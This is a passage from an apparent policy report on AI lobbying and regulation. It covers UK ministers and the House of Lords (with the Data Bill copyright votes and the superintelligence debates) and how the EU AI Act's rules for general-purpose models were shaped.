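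Burnham also credited conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. He said people in the companies had told him that governments needed to intervene and that even they were worried. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. In September the King had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland, which led to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The companies' influence would help explain why ministers sound alarmed yet prefer international principles to a British law. Ministers could also have reached that position without that influence, since Britain can't control what American laboratories do.

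The G20 presidency explains the timing and form of the principles better than it explains the concern behind them. Britain was due to take over from the United States after a summit in Miami in December, so Burnham needed something to propose, but he could have chosen another subject.

The select committee plausibly influenced the wording. Three of Burnham's principles overlap with the gaps it identified, and Liam Byrne told him about the overlap. But Narayan had announced work on independent verification on 12 October, the day before the committee's first hearing, and the ideas were common among AI researchers. The committee may have had more effect by making ministers explain themselves in public, since Narayan knew in September that a hearing was coming.

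Other parliamentarians pressed ministers on different problems. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action on discrimination, privacy and the lack of any remedy for people harmed by AI in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also complained that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Burnham's four principles cover little of this.

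Ministers did mention the public. In his October speech, Narayan said he understood why people were anxious about their jobs and their children's future, and that they had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees. One of those employees was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. When asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Narayan said the risks had grown (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Politicians can learn of such concern from polls, the news or their own families as well as from constituents' letters.

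Neither of Narayan's written statements mentions a campaign group or constituents' letters, nor does the account of Burnham's evidence from the Prime Minister's Office. That is weak evidence that they had no effect, because ministers rarely admit to being lobbied and a warning from government scientists sounds more respectable. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026. Its best claim to influence is probably the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In March it helped MPs draft an amendment that would have added powers over dangerous AI systems, and in October ministers said they were considering the loss of control under the same bill. But ministers talked about reporting and learning from incidents, not about an emergency switch, and after the summer they might have looked at this bill anyway. MPs and paid staff, rather than volunteers, did most of the work on the amendment.

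The incidents seem the most likely main cause, with expert advice shaping the policy response and the G20 giving ministers a deadline. Campaigners may have made MPs more familiar with the subject before July, which would have helped the warnings get attention, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### How often ministers met AI companies

The best count of ministers' meetings about AI comes from lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI. They used departments' published meeting records and the official register of consultant lobbyists from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings across all departments, including 314 at the technology department, where there were about five a week. Industry had 8.7 meetings there for every one with anyone else. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

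The figures for the technology department are not quite consistent. The assessors count 28 meetings with people outside industry. At 8.7 industry meetings for each of those, there would be about 244 with industry and 272 in total, but the total given is 314. Perhaps the assessors left some meetings unclassified, but industry had far more access either way.

Companies' 530 meetings with ministers can't be compared directly with ControlAI's 160 or so briefings as a measure of lobbying effort, as the assessors themselves say. Only ministers have to publish their meetings, so there is no matching figure for companies' meetings with backbenchers. The published records also leave out special advisers and informal contact. A meeting with a minister might be about a new data centre, and one with a backbencher is much less likely to change policy.

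The count also ends seven months before Burnham took office. It helps show whose advice ministers were hearing while the promised bill was on hold, but not why they changed their tone in 2026.

### What happens to a constituent's letter

Ruth can write to Narayan directly, but an official would normally answer. If her MP forwards the letter with a covering note, a minister will usually sign the reply. The department's correspondence team logs the letter and sends it to the officials who work on AI. They draft an answer, largely from wording ministers have already approved. The MP then passes the signed reply to Ruth. This generally takes several weeks, and longer if the letter first goes to the wrong department.

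The reply is unlikely to tell her anything new, since even a select committee chair can learn very little from one. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

Ruth's letter may still have a small effect that she can't see. Officials may notice that letters about AI are increasing and tell the minister. An MP who forwards a tenth such letter may start to take an interest. She can improve her chances by asking a question that standard wording doesn't cover, such as whether the government will require companies to report near misses, and when it will decide.

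Several kinds of evidence could show whether constituents mattered:

- Departments' monthly counts of letters from MPs about AI. A rise before July 2026 would be more telling than a later one, because the incidents would have prompted letters as well as policy. Anyone can ask for these figures under the Freedom of Information Act.
- Advice to ministers that cites constituents' letters as a reason to act. Departments can often withhold such advice, so it may not appear for years.
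- An account from a minister or adviser who has left office and has no campaign to flatter.
- A detail in government policy that volunteers had asked for and experts, companies and committees had not.

No such evidence has become public so far. The correspondence counts would be the easiest to get, and PauseAI UK or ControlAI could request them now.

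## Lobbying the House of Lords, whose members have no constituents

Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, has only one MP, but she can write to any of the nearly 800 members of the House of Lords. None of them represents a constituency, so none owes her a reply. Peers defeat the government in votes far more often than MPs do, but MPs can reverse nearly everything peers decide.

### Who sits in the Lords

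In June 2026 the House had 775 eligible members, according to UK Parliament's *Lords membership*. They included 246 Conservatives, 216 Labour peers, 74 Liberal Democrats, 22 bishops and 156 crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Many crossbenchers are former judges, scientists, officials or military officers. Labour had 28% of the seats, so the government usually loses if the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both vote against it in large numbers. When those two parties disagree, crossbenchers often decide the result.

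Party leaders choose most new peers, and some peers have been campaigners. *Political Peerages July 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists Alison Garnham, the chief executive of the Child Poverty Action Group, among the Labour nominations.

A minority of members sat by inheritance until April 2026, when an Act passed in March ended their right to sit. The House of Lords Library lists 85 hereditary peers who still had seats on 10 March, of whom 29 received life peerages that allowed them to stay. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had opened a debate on superintelligence in January, was not among the 29, so ControlAI lost one of its keenest supporters in the House.

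Parties in the Lords have whips, but the penalties for defying them are much milder than in the Commons. If a party suspends a peer, the peer keeps the seat and can still vote. One peer who had lost the Labour whip told the House in 2025 that members were there "to pursue the principles we believe in", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Crossbenchers receive no voting instructions from a party.

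### How to approach a peer

No convention limits whom a peer can help. UK Parliament's *Find Members of the House of Lords* gives contact details and lets anyone search by policy interest, such as science and technology. Ruth could also look for peers who have taught, worked in chemistry or spoken about AI.

Lobbyists benefit from checking that a peer attends. UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026), an answer to a peer's question, reports that 140 members attended less than 20% of the time between mid-May and mid-September. They included 48 crossbenchers, about three in ten of that group. A committee has proposed removing members who attend so rarely.

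Peers have no budget for staff, so a thousand template emails would mostly annoy the person reading them. A short letter about one clause of one bill, sent to a few peers who are already working on it, is more likely to influence them. Peers don't need the writer's vote or care where the writer lives, so the letter has to tell them something useful.

### What the Lords can do to a bill

Peers can propose amendments to any part of a government bill. Unlike in the Commons, no Speaker can leave amendments out of the debate, and ministers can't impose a timetable. A peer can therefore count on debating a relevant amendment on AI, and can usually force a vote.

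If the Lords changes a bill, the Commons can accept the change, reject it or offer an alternative. The bill goes back and forth until both Houses agree on the text, a process known as ping-pong. The bill fails if there is "double insistence", meaning that one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, with neither offering an alternative.

Several rules and customs favour MPs:

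- The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let most bills become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes them in two successive sessions, with about a year in between. They don't cover bills that began in the Lords.
- Under the Salisbury convention, peers don't vote down or wreck a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise, though they can amend it.
- Peers don't insist on an amendment if MPs reject it because it would cost public money. They can propose a different one.

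The Salisbury convention could help AI campaigners if ministers introduced the AI law that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, because peers who dislike regulation would then be expected to let it through in some form. But nobody can use the convention to make ministers introduce the law.

### Baroness Kidron's amendments on AI and copyright

The longest recent dispute between the two Houses over AI concerned the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill about how organisations use and share data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and crossbencher, wanted it to protect writers, musicians and artists whose work AI developers had used without permission. Copyright holders can sue, but only if they know a developer has used their work. Kidron's amendments would have made developers disclose which works they had used.

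The table gives the votes in 2025. The first result comes from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and the other Lords results also come from Parliament's records. The Commons figures come from Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* and Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

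| Lords vote | What peers supported | For and against | What happened in the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Part of a package requiring AI developers to respect copyright, with a regulator to enforce it | 145–126 | The government removed the package in March; MPs rejected a revived version by 287 to 88 in May |
| 12 May | Amendment 49B: ministers must make regulations on disclosing data used in AI models | 272–125 | MPs rejected it by 297 to 168 on 14 May |
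| 19 May | Amendment 49D: similar regulations for copyright works, with a draft due six months after a government report | 289–118 | MPs rejected it on 22 May |
| 2 June | Amendment 49F: a ministerial statement within three months of the report, and a draft bill | 242–116 | MPs rejected it by 317 to 185 on 3 June |
| 4 June | Amendment 49F again, unchanged | 221–116 | MPs replaced it with government amendments on 10 June |

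Peers weakened their amendments as the dispute went on. In May, they wanted regulations with legal force. The text of 49F, published by UK Parliament, shows that by June they were asking ministers to state their view on the scale of copyright infringement and bring forward a draft bill, but MPs still said no.

Ministers argued that they needed to analyse 11,500 consultation responses before changing the law. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told MPs that 49D wasn't comprehensive enough and promised working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). But the formal reason MPs gave the Lords was that 49D "would involve charges on public funds", as the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records, so Kidron had to propose a new amendment instead of insisting on the old one.

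MPs gave peers more room to insist on 49F, and on 4 June Kidron asked them to do so. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, warned that this could make "the entire Bill" fall, including new offences for sexual deepfakes and help for bereaved parents who want their child's data (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). The warning was serious because the Parliament Acts don't apply to bills that start in the Lords, as this one had, so ministers would have had to begin again with a new bill.

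Peers voted to insist anyway, so for a few days they had real power over the bill. But Kidron and her ally Lord Berkeley of Knighton both said they had no wish to destroy it, and ministers could see that they meant it. The government avoided double insistence by offering its own amendments as an alternative, although Jones acknowledged that she had already put the same ones to the Lords. On 11 June Berkeley proposed another version, which copyright holders would enforce in court at no cost to the government. The two Houses agreed the bill that day without his amendment.

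The number of peers voting with Kidron had also fallen, from 289 on 19 May to 221 on 4 June. According to Westminster Brief, one Conservative said on 11 June that his party whipped its peers not to challenge the Commons "over and again", though he was willing to defy the whip. By then peers had spent nine and a half hours on the last four rounds of ping-pong.

Conservatives cast 83 of the 221 votes (38%) for insisting on 49F, according to UK Parliament's list. They supplied 63% of the majority when peers insisted on changes to workers' rights that October (UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025)) and 58% in a similar vote on schools the following April (UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026)). Kidron's majority drew unusually widely from all sides of the House. It is therefore better evidence that peers found her case convincing, since many defeats in the Lords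 mainly show that the official opposition opposed something.

### What the government conceded

Ministers gave way on timing and information but not on disclosure. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*, pressure from the Lords led them to promise reports on copyright and AI within nine months instead of 12, and a progress statement. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) confirms that the final Act required an economic impact assessment within nine months. Ministers also set up a cross-party working group of parliamentarians.

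These concessions may have mattered more than they seemed to at the time. The nine-month deadline passed in March 2026, and ministers set out a new approach to copyright that month. In July a minister told peers that the government's earlier proposals had lacked the support of the creative industry, the technology industry "or indeed of noble Lords", according to UK Parliament. She still wouldn't commit to a law on transparency. The deadline probably made it harder for ministers to delay, but the creative industries had also opposed the earlier proposals loudly outside Parliament, so peers were not solely responsible for the change.

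For AI safety campaigners, the result is discouraging. Kidron had the support of Elton John, Paul McCartney and an industry that, according to one peer, had 2.4 million workers, and there was a bill already in progress that she could amend. Her supporters won all five votes and still failed to create a legal duty for AI developers. Campaigners who want a superintelligence ban have a much smaller base of support and a more ambitious demand.

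### The January debates on superintelligence

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, said she understood from the group's briefings that nobody was close to a technical solution (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

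Other speakers had different worries. Kidron thought Britain was becoming dangerously dependent on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett, a Green, talked about power cuts and suspected that companies were exaggerating how close they were to human-level AI. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one that Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for more than a couple of days. Harding argued that society can decide what it will allow before the technology arrives.

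Lord Leong, replying for the government, said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether that gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out at what level to regulate, and that he personally thought one bill covering everything would be very difficult.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he too thanked ControlAI. He pointed out that governments had agreed to ban chemical weapons and reduce nuclear arsenals in difficult times, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

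Nine other peers spoke before the minister, each with about four minutes. Four broadly supported Hunt, among them the Bishop of Hereford, who thought a moratorium the only safe course until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love. The other five were doubtful or opposed, according to Parallel Parliament (2026):

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's government would not regulate AI or help others to do so.
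- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and Oxford engineering professor, thought it would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consider a legal duty on companies to open their models to safety testing.
- Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Labour, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.
- Lord Patel, a crossbencher, said moratoriums don't work and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries.
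- Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped.

Markham was arguing against a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt hadn't proposed. His stronger point was that an agreement needs inspection, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Whether it would be easier to hide depends on how much computing power it takes. In the earlier debate Lord Goldsmith had noted that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with a small number of specialised machines, which governments could monitor. Markham is probably wrong about hiding it if frontier training continues to need enormous data centres, but he may be right if training comes to need much less computing power.

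The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, didn't say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She repeated what Kanishka Narayan had told MPs in December about existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, and declined to speculate about legislation. On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked in an oral question when the government would regulate. Leong answered that ministers would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

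These debates were public acts, the third of the four steps, but the government's answer hardly changed from one debate to the next. They are also better evidence about paid briefings than about volunteers, because the peers who acknowledged ControlAI's help thanked its advisers.

### Lord Holmes's campaign for an AI bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, has spent years trying to get a general law on AI. His first Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, would have created an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators. It passed the Lords in May 2024, but the general election stopped it before MPs could debate it. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but that version didn't become law either. Peers can take up one another's bills fairly easily, but in the Commons a peer's bill needs an MP to adopt it and competes with backbench MPs' bills for the same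 few Fridays.

On 4 June 2026 Holmes tried a debate instead. He complained that AI systems were rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge and with little chance of redress. He asked for common principles in law, labels on AI products and a responsible officer for AI in businesses. Most speakers wanted legislation but disagreed about what kind. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former senior judge, preferred a single regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, wanted a short law giving duties to existing regulators. Harding asked again for a commission. Lord Young of Acton opposed more regulation because he thought it would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

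Tarassenko had prepared a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent body in law, so that a later government couldn't simply close it, but the bill wasn't drawn in the Lords ballot. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, asked why the government had dropped its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. When Harper pressed the same question, Lloyd said that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors. Lloyd's answer is a reason for a hospital regulator to supervise AI in hospitals, but it leaves open who should examine a model before anyone has decided where to use it.

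Holmes tried again on 16 July, asking whether an AI bill would give investors and citizens more clarity. The minister replied that the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to". In October, a peer asked about a regular slot for questions on AI. The Lords' Procedure and Privileges Committee had no plans to try one, according to UK Parliament, because peers could already ask about AI through the existing kinds of question.

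### Whether peers are worth lobbying

Peers have no casework and no seat to defend, so they have more time than MPs for AI risk and can pursue an unfashionable cause for years. Lord Clement-Jones has co-chaired the cross-party group on AI for nine years. Some peers also know the field well enough to improve a proposal before ministers see it. ControlAI has found peers receptive, since they make up about half of its supporters at Westminster.

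But members' expertise doesn't always help campaigners. Tarassenko was among the best-qualified speakers in January, and he rejected the moratorium. A volunteer who writes to a scientist in the Lords will probably be asked about enforcement. The volunteer might do better to ask for mandatory testing, which Tarassenko was already willing to consider.

Peers' outside jobs can also give them a stake in the outcome. Clement-Jones advises a law firm on AI policy, and Lord Black, who called for stronger protection of copyright in June, is deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group. Both declared these interests. *Lords on Boards* (Macartney, 2026), whose research team compiled records of members' finances, found that more than 260 peers hold several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each. This suggests that peers are unrepresentative of the public, though it doesn't show that any of them voted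 to protect an investment.

The more serious objection to lobbying peers is that nobody elected them. Simon Opher, a Labour MP, argues in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue* (2026) that Parliament should now change the chamber. People who want democratic control over AI companies may feel uneasy about relying on legislators whom voters can't remove. Ministers also exploit peers' unelected status. When peers defeat the government, ministers can answer that the elected House has decided, and most peers eventually accept this.

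Lobbying the Lords is therefore most useful when a suitable government bill is already before Parliament and the request is small enough for ministers to accept. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was such a bill in autumn 2026. Ruth could ask a peer working on it to propose a duty to report near misses, which ministers were already considering. Even the threat of a defeat might persuade ministers to write their own version. A superintelligence ban would be outside the bill's scope and far beyond what ministers would concede.

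### Comparison with the US Senate

Voters elect US senators, and the House of Representatives can't pass a law without the Senate. When the Senate voted by a large margin in July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a bill, the House had to pass the bill without the ban or keep negotiating, and it passed the bill. Kidron's amendments also passed the House of Lords by large margins, but MPs could keep sending them back until peers gave up.

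Ruth can lobby any peer, whereas a senator's office has good reason to favour people from the senator's own state. But if the aim is a treaty on superintelligence, an American volunteer gains more by persuading a senator than Ruth does by persuading a peer. Under the US Constitution's treaty procedure, the United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agree. In the UK, the government can ratify a treaty over the Lords' objections if it explains its reasons, and only the Commons can keep blocking ratification.

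## Where outsiders could influence the EU AI Act

The European Commission began work on the AI Act before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so outsiders argued about what the law should contain, while British campaigners are still trying to get one started. A different small group wrote the text at each stage, and most of the 705 MEPs then in the European Parliament only voted on the result.

### Who wrote the text at each stage

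| Stage | Dates | Who wrote the text | How outsiders could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early advice | 2018–2020 | An expert group, then Commission officials | A seat on the group, or a reply to a public consultation |
| Proposal | April 2021 | Commission officials | Meetings with officials |
| Council's position | 2021 to December 2022 | The government holding the Council's six-month presidency, with officials from the other 26 | A national government |
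| Parliament's position | December 2021 to June 2023 | Two rapporteurs, who bargained with MEPs from the other political groups | Those MEPs and their assistants |
| Trilogues | June to December 2023 | Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission | Mainly existing contacts, since the talks were closed |
| Code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | About a dozen independent experts appointed by the Commission | An application to take part, then written comments |
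| Amendments | November 2025 to June 2026 | The Commission, then a new set of rapporteurs and national officials | The same routes as for the original Act |

The Commission set up its expert group in June 2018, and the group published ethics guidelines the next year. In February 2020, a Commission white paper laid out five options for regulating AI. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the April 2021 proposal drew on the guidelines, the white paper, and a wide consultation.

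Companies were involved from the beginning. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Camille Schyns writes that industry representatives dominated the expert group. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wanted to draw red lines against AI that people can no longer understand or control, but nobody took him seriously, according to the same organisation's *Byte by byte* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its conclusions need some caution, but it publishes many of the documents and meeting counts behind them.

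### How general-purpose AI got into the Act

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants would have counted as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so the proposal gave its developer no specific duties. According to Council minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission had seen no need to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

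The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told the Commission in August 2021 that the law should cover those risks. Three months later, the Council's first draft mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to exempt it, so the timing is poor evidence that the institute had any influence. France then took over the Council presidency and proposed requirements for general-purpose AI, with developers checking their own compliance. Minutes from May 2022 show that governments disagreed, and some wanted no rules for these systems.

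Google and Microsoft opposed the French idea. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the next presidency, that the Act needed no section on them. Both thought the duties should fall on whoever adapts a model for a risky purpose, such as a hospital that uses one to sort patients. They had a reasonable point, because nobody can test a tool for every purpose in advance. But the hospital can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so if the developer has no duties, nobody who can fix a fault has to.

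OpenAI made a similar case. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September it sent the Commission and Council a seven-page paper. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The US government also wrote to the Czech presidency that autumn, calling the proposed duties very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

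In December 2022, days after ChatGPT was released, the Council adopted the position that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but that the Commission should decide later which ones. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half at least.

### The Parliament's version

MEPs had proposed thousands of amendments by June 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system without a fixed use as high-risk. A conservative group wanted to exempt general-purpose AI, and the two largest groups of the centre and centre-right wanted to impose a few limited duties on it.

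In March 2023, the two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, proposed going well beyond those limited duties. According to Fortune (2023), their proposals would have required developers to submit to outside audits of a model's performance, predictability and safety, and to document any risks they couldn't reduce. They also suggested classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

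Lobbyists responded at once, and MEPs registered 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month of Corporate Europe Observatory's count, which ran to October. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four meetings each. Over the whole period, industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings, and civil society groups had about one in ten.

By June the MEPs had dropped the high-risk label. The Parliament's version instead created a category called "foundation models", whose developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had used. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. The MEPs had also dropped an amendment OpenAI opposed, which would have made systems high-risk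 if people could mistake their output for human work.

OpenAI avoided the high-risk label. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. That is partly right, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked the remaining duties enough to suggest in May that the company might leave Europe, though he later withdrew the suggestion. MEPs also had their own reasons to drop the label. Axel Voss, a German conservative who took part in the negotiations, thought it would cover many harmless activities.

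### France, Germany and Italy object

In the trilogues that autumn, negotiators discussed dividing foundation models into tiers, with regular outside checks on the most capable. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top tier. It had also warned that developers were racing to build systems whose dangers they themselves described.

The press reported the plan on 17 October. Microsoft had already sent governments a revised position dated 13 October, which accepted rules for the most capable models and opposed them for the rest. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier. Meta had earlier sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side, with its own wording in a fourth column. Such detailed work takes money and full-time lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that even rights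 groups struggle to compete with it, so a volunteer would have had little chance of doing so.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes them as calling this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued, much as Google had, that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself" (ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*).

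France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, also under President Emmanuel Macron, but by late 2023 it had a company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former digital minister and ally of Macron, had helped found it and was leading its lobbying, according to Fortune (2023). O wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a start-up with money from SAP and Bosch. Officials from all three countries had met technology companies in October, and Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, left that meeting calling for "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

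The three governments could threaten to block the whole law in the Council. They represent about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed the support of just one other government, from a country of any size. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

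Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It gave general-purpose AI what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls "a parallel governance track", separate from the rules on high-risk uses. All 27 governments accepted the text in February 2024, including the three that had objected.

| Version | What developers of general-purpose models would have to do |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Nothing specific |
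| Council, December 2022 | Meet some of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had chosen them |
| Rapporteurs, March 2023 | Submit to outside audits, and document the remaining risks |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Deal with foreseeable risks, and summarise copyrighted training data |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Follow a code of conduct |
| Final Act, July 2024 | Document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |

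The final Act places a model in the most powerful group by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that anyone can download and modify under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are in the most powerful group. Macron had lobbied for exemptions of this kind on behalf of companies such as Mistral. The Act does not require outside audits for any of these models.

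### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission left those details to a code of practice, which about a dozen independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code.

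Companies used this access to push for a weaker code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that in a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach". The investigation concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on" (Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*).

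The code nevertheless restored part of what the companies had defeated in 2023. Under its safety chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models, developers should bring in independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Meta refused to sign the code. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does.

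The code was still the main guide for developers of general-purpose models in late 2026. By October, the Commission had not requested technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note. Developers who followed official standards would be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but following the code doesn't give them that presumption. The Commission's AI Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about mid-2027. That would be the obvious time to consider Benifei's suggestion, made at PauseAI's Brussels conference, that the code cover systems companies use only internally.

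### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify and delay parts of the Act. The Commission's main practical reason was that the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk systems had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one.

The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). MEPs approved it in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval by the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The deal delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices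 from August 2027 to August 2028.

Critics attacked the amendments from opposite directions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) traced the Commission's wider package of digital proposals, article by article, to the demands of large technology companies. The same groups estimated that technology companies were by then spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023 (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). But the missing standards were a real problem, and governments might well have delayed the rules even without lobbying.

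The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The negotiators also added a ban on AI systems made to produce sexualised deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Early that year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, which probably helped get the ban added. Once a suitable law is moving through Brussels, MEPs and governments can add measures the Commission hadn't planned, even if the law is meant to cut regulation.

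### Whether the companies won

Who seems to have won depends on what one compares the final Act with. Corporate Europe Observatory mostly compares it with stricter drafts, and so finds that companies won. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compares earlier EU laws with the outcome if the EU had passed nothing.

They placed the possible outcomes of a dispute on a line from 0 to 100 and scored each lobbyist's success as

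*s* = |*x* − *r*| − |*x* − *o*|

where *x* is what the lobbyist wanted, *r* is the result if no law passes and *o* is the actual outcome. The score is positive if the law brought the lobbyist closer to their goal.

Suppose 0 means no duties for general-purpose AI and 100 means treating all of it as high-risk. In this invented example, a company wants 20, a campaign group wants 100, and the final Act comes out at 50. Each side's score is the distance from its position to the reference point *r*, minus the distance from its position to the final Act. If *r* is the 2021 proposal, at 0, the company scores 20 − 30 = −10, a small loss, and the campaign group scores 100 − 50 = +50. If *r* is instead the rapporteurs' draft of March 2023, placed at 90, the company scores 70 − 30 = +40 and the group scores 10 − 50 = −40. Both calculations are correct, because the companies failed to keep the Act as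 it was in 2021 but did stop the strictest version.

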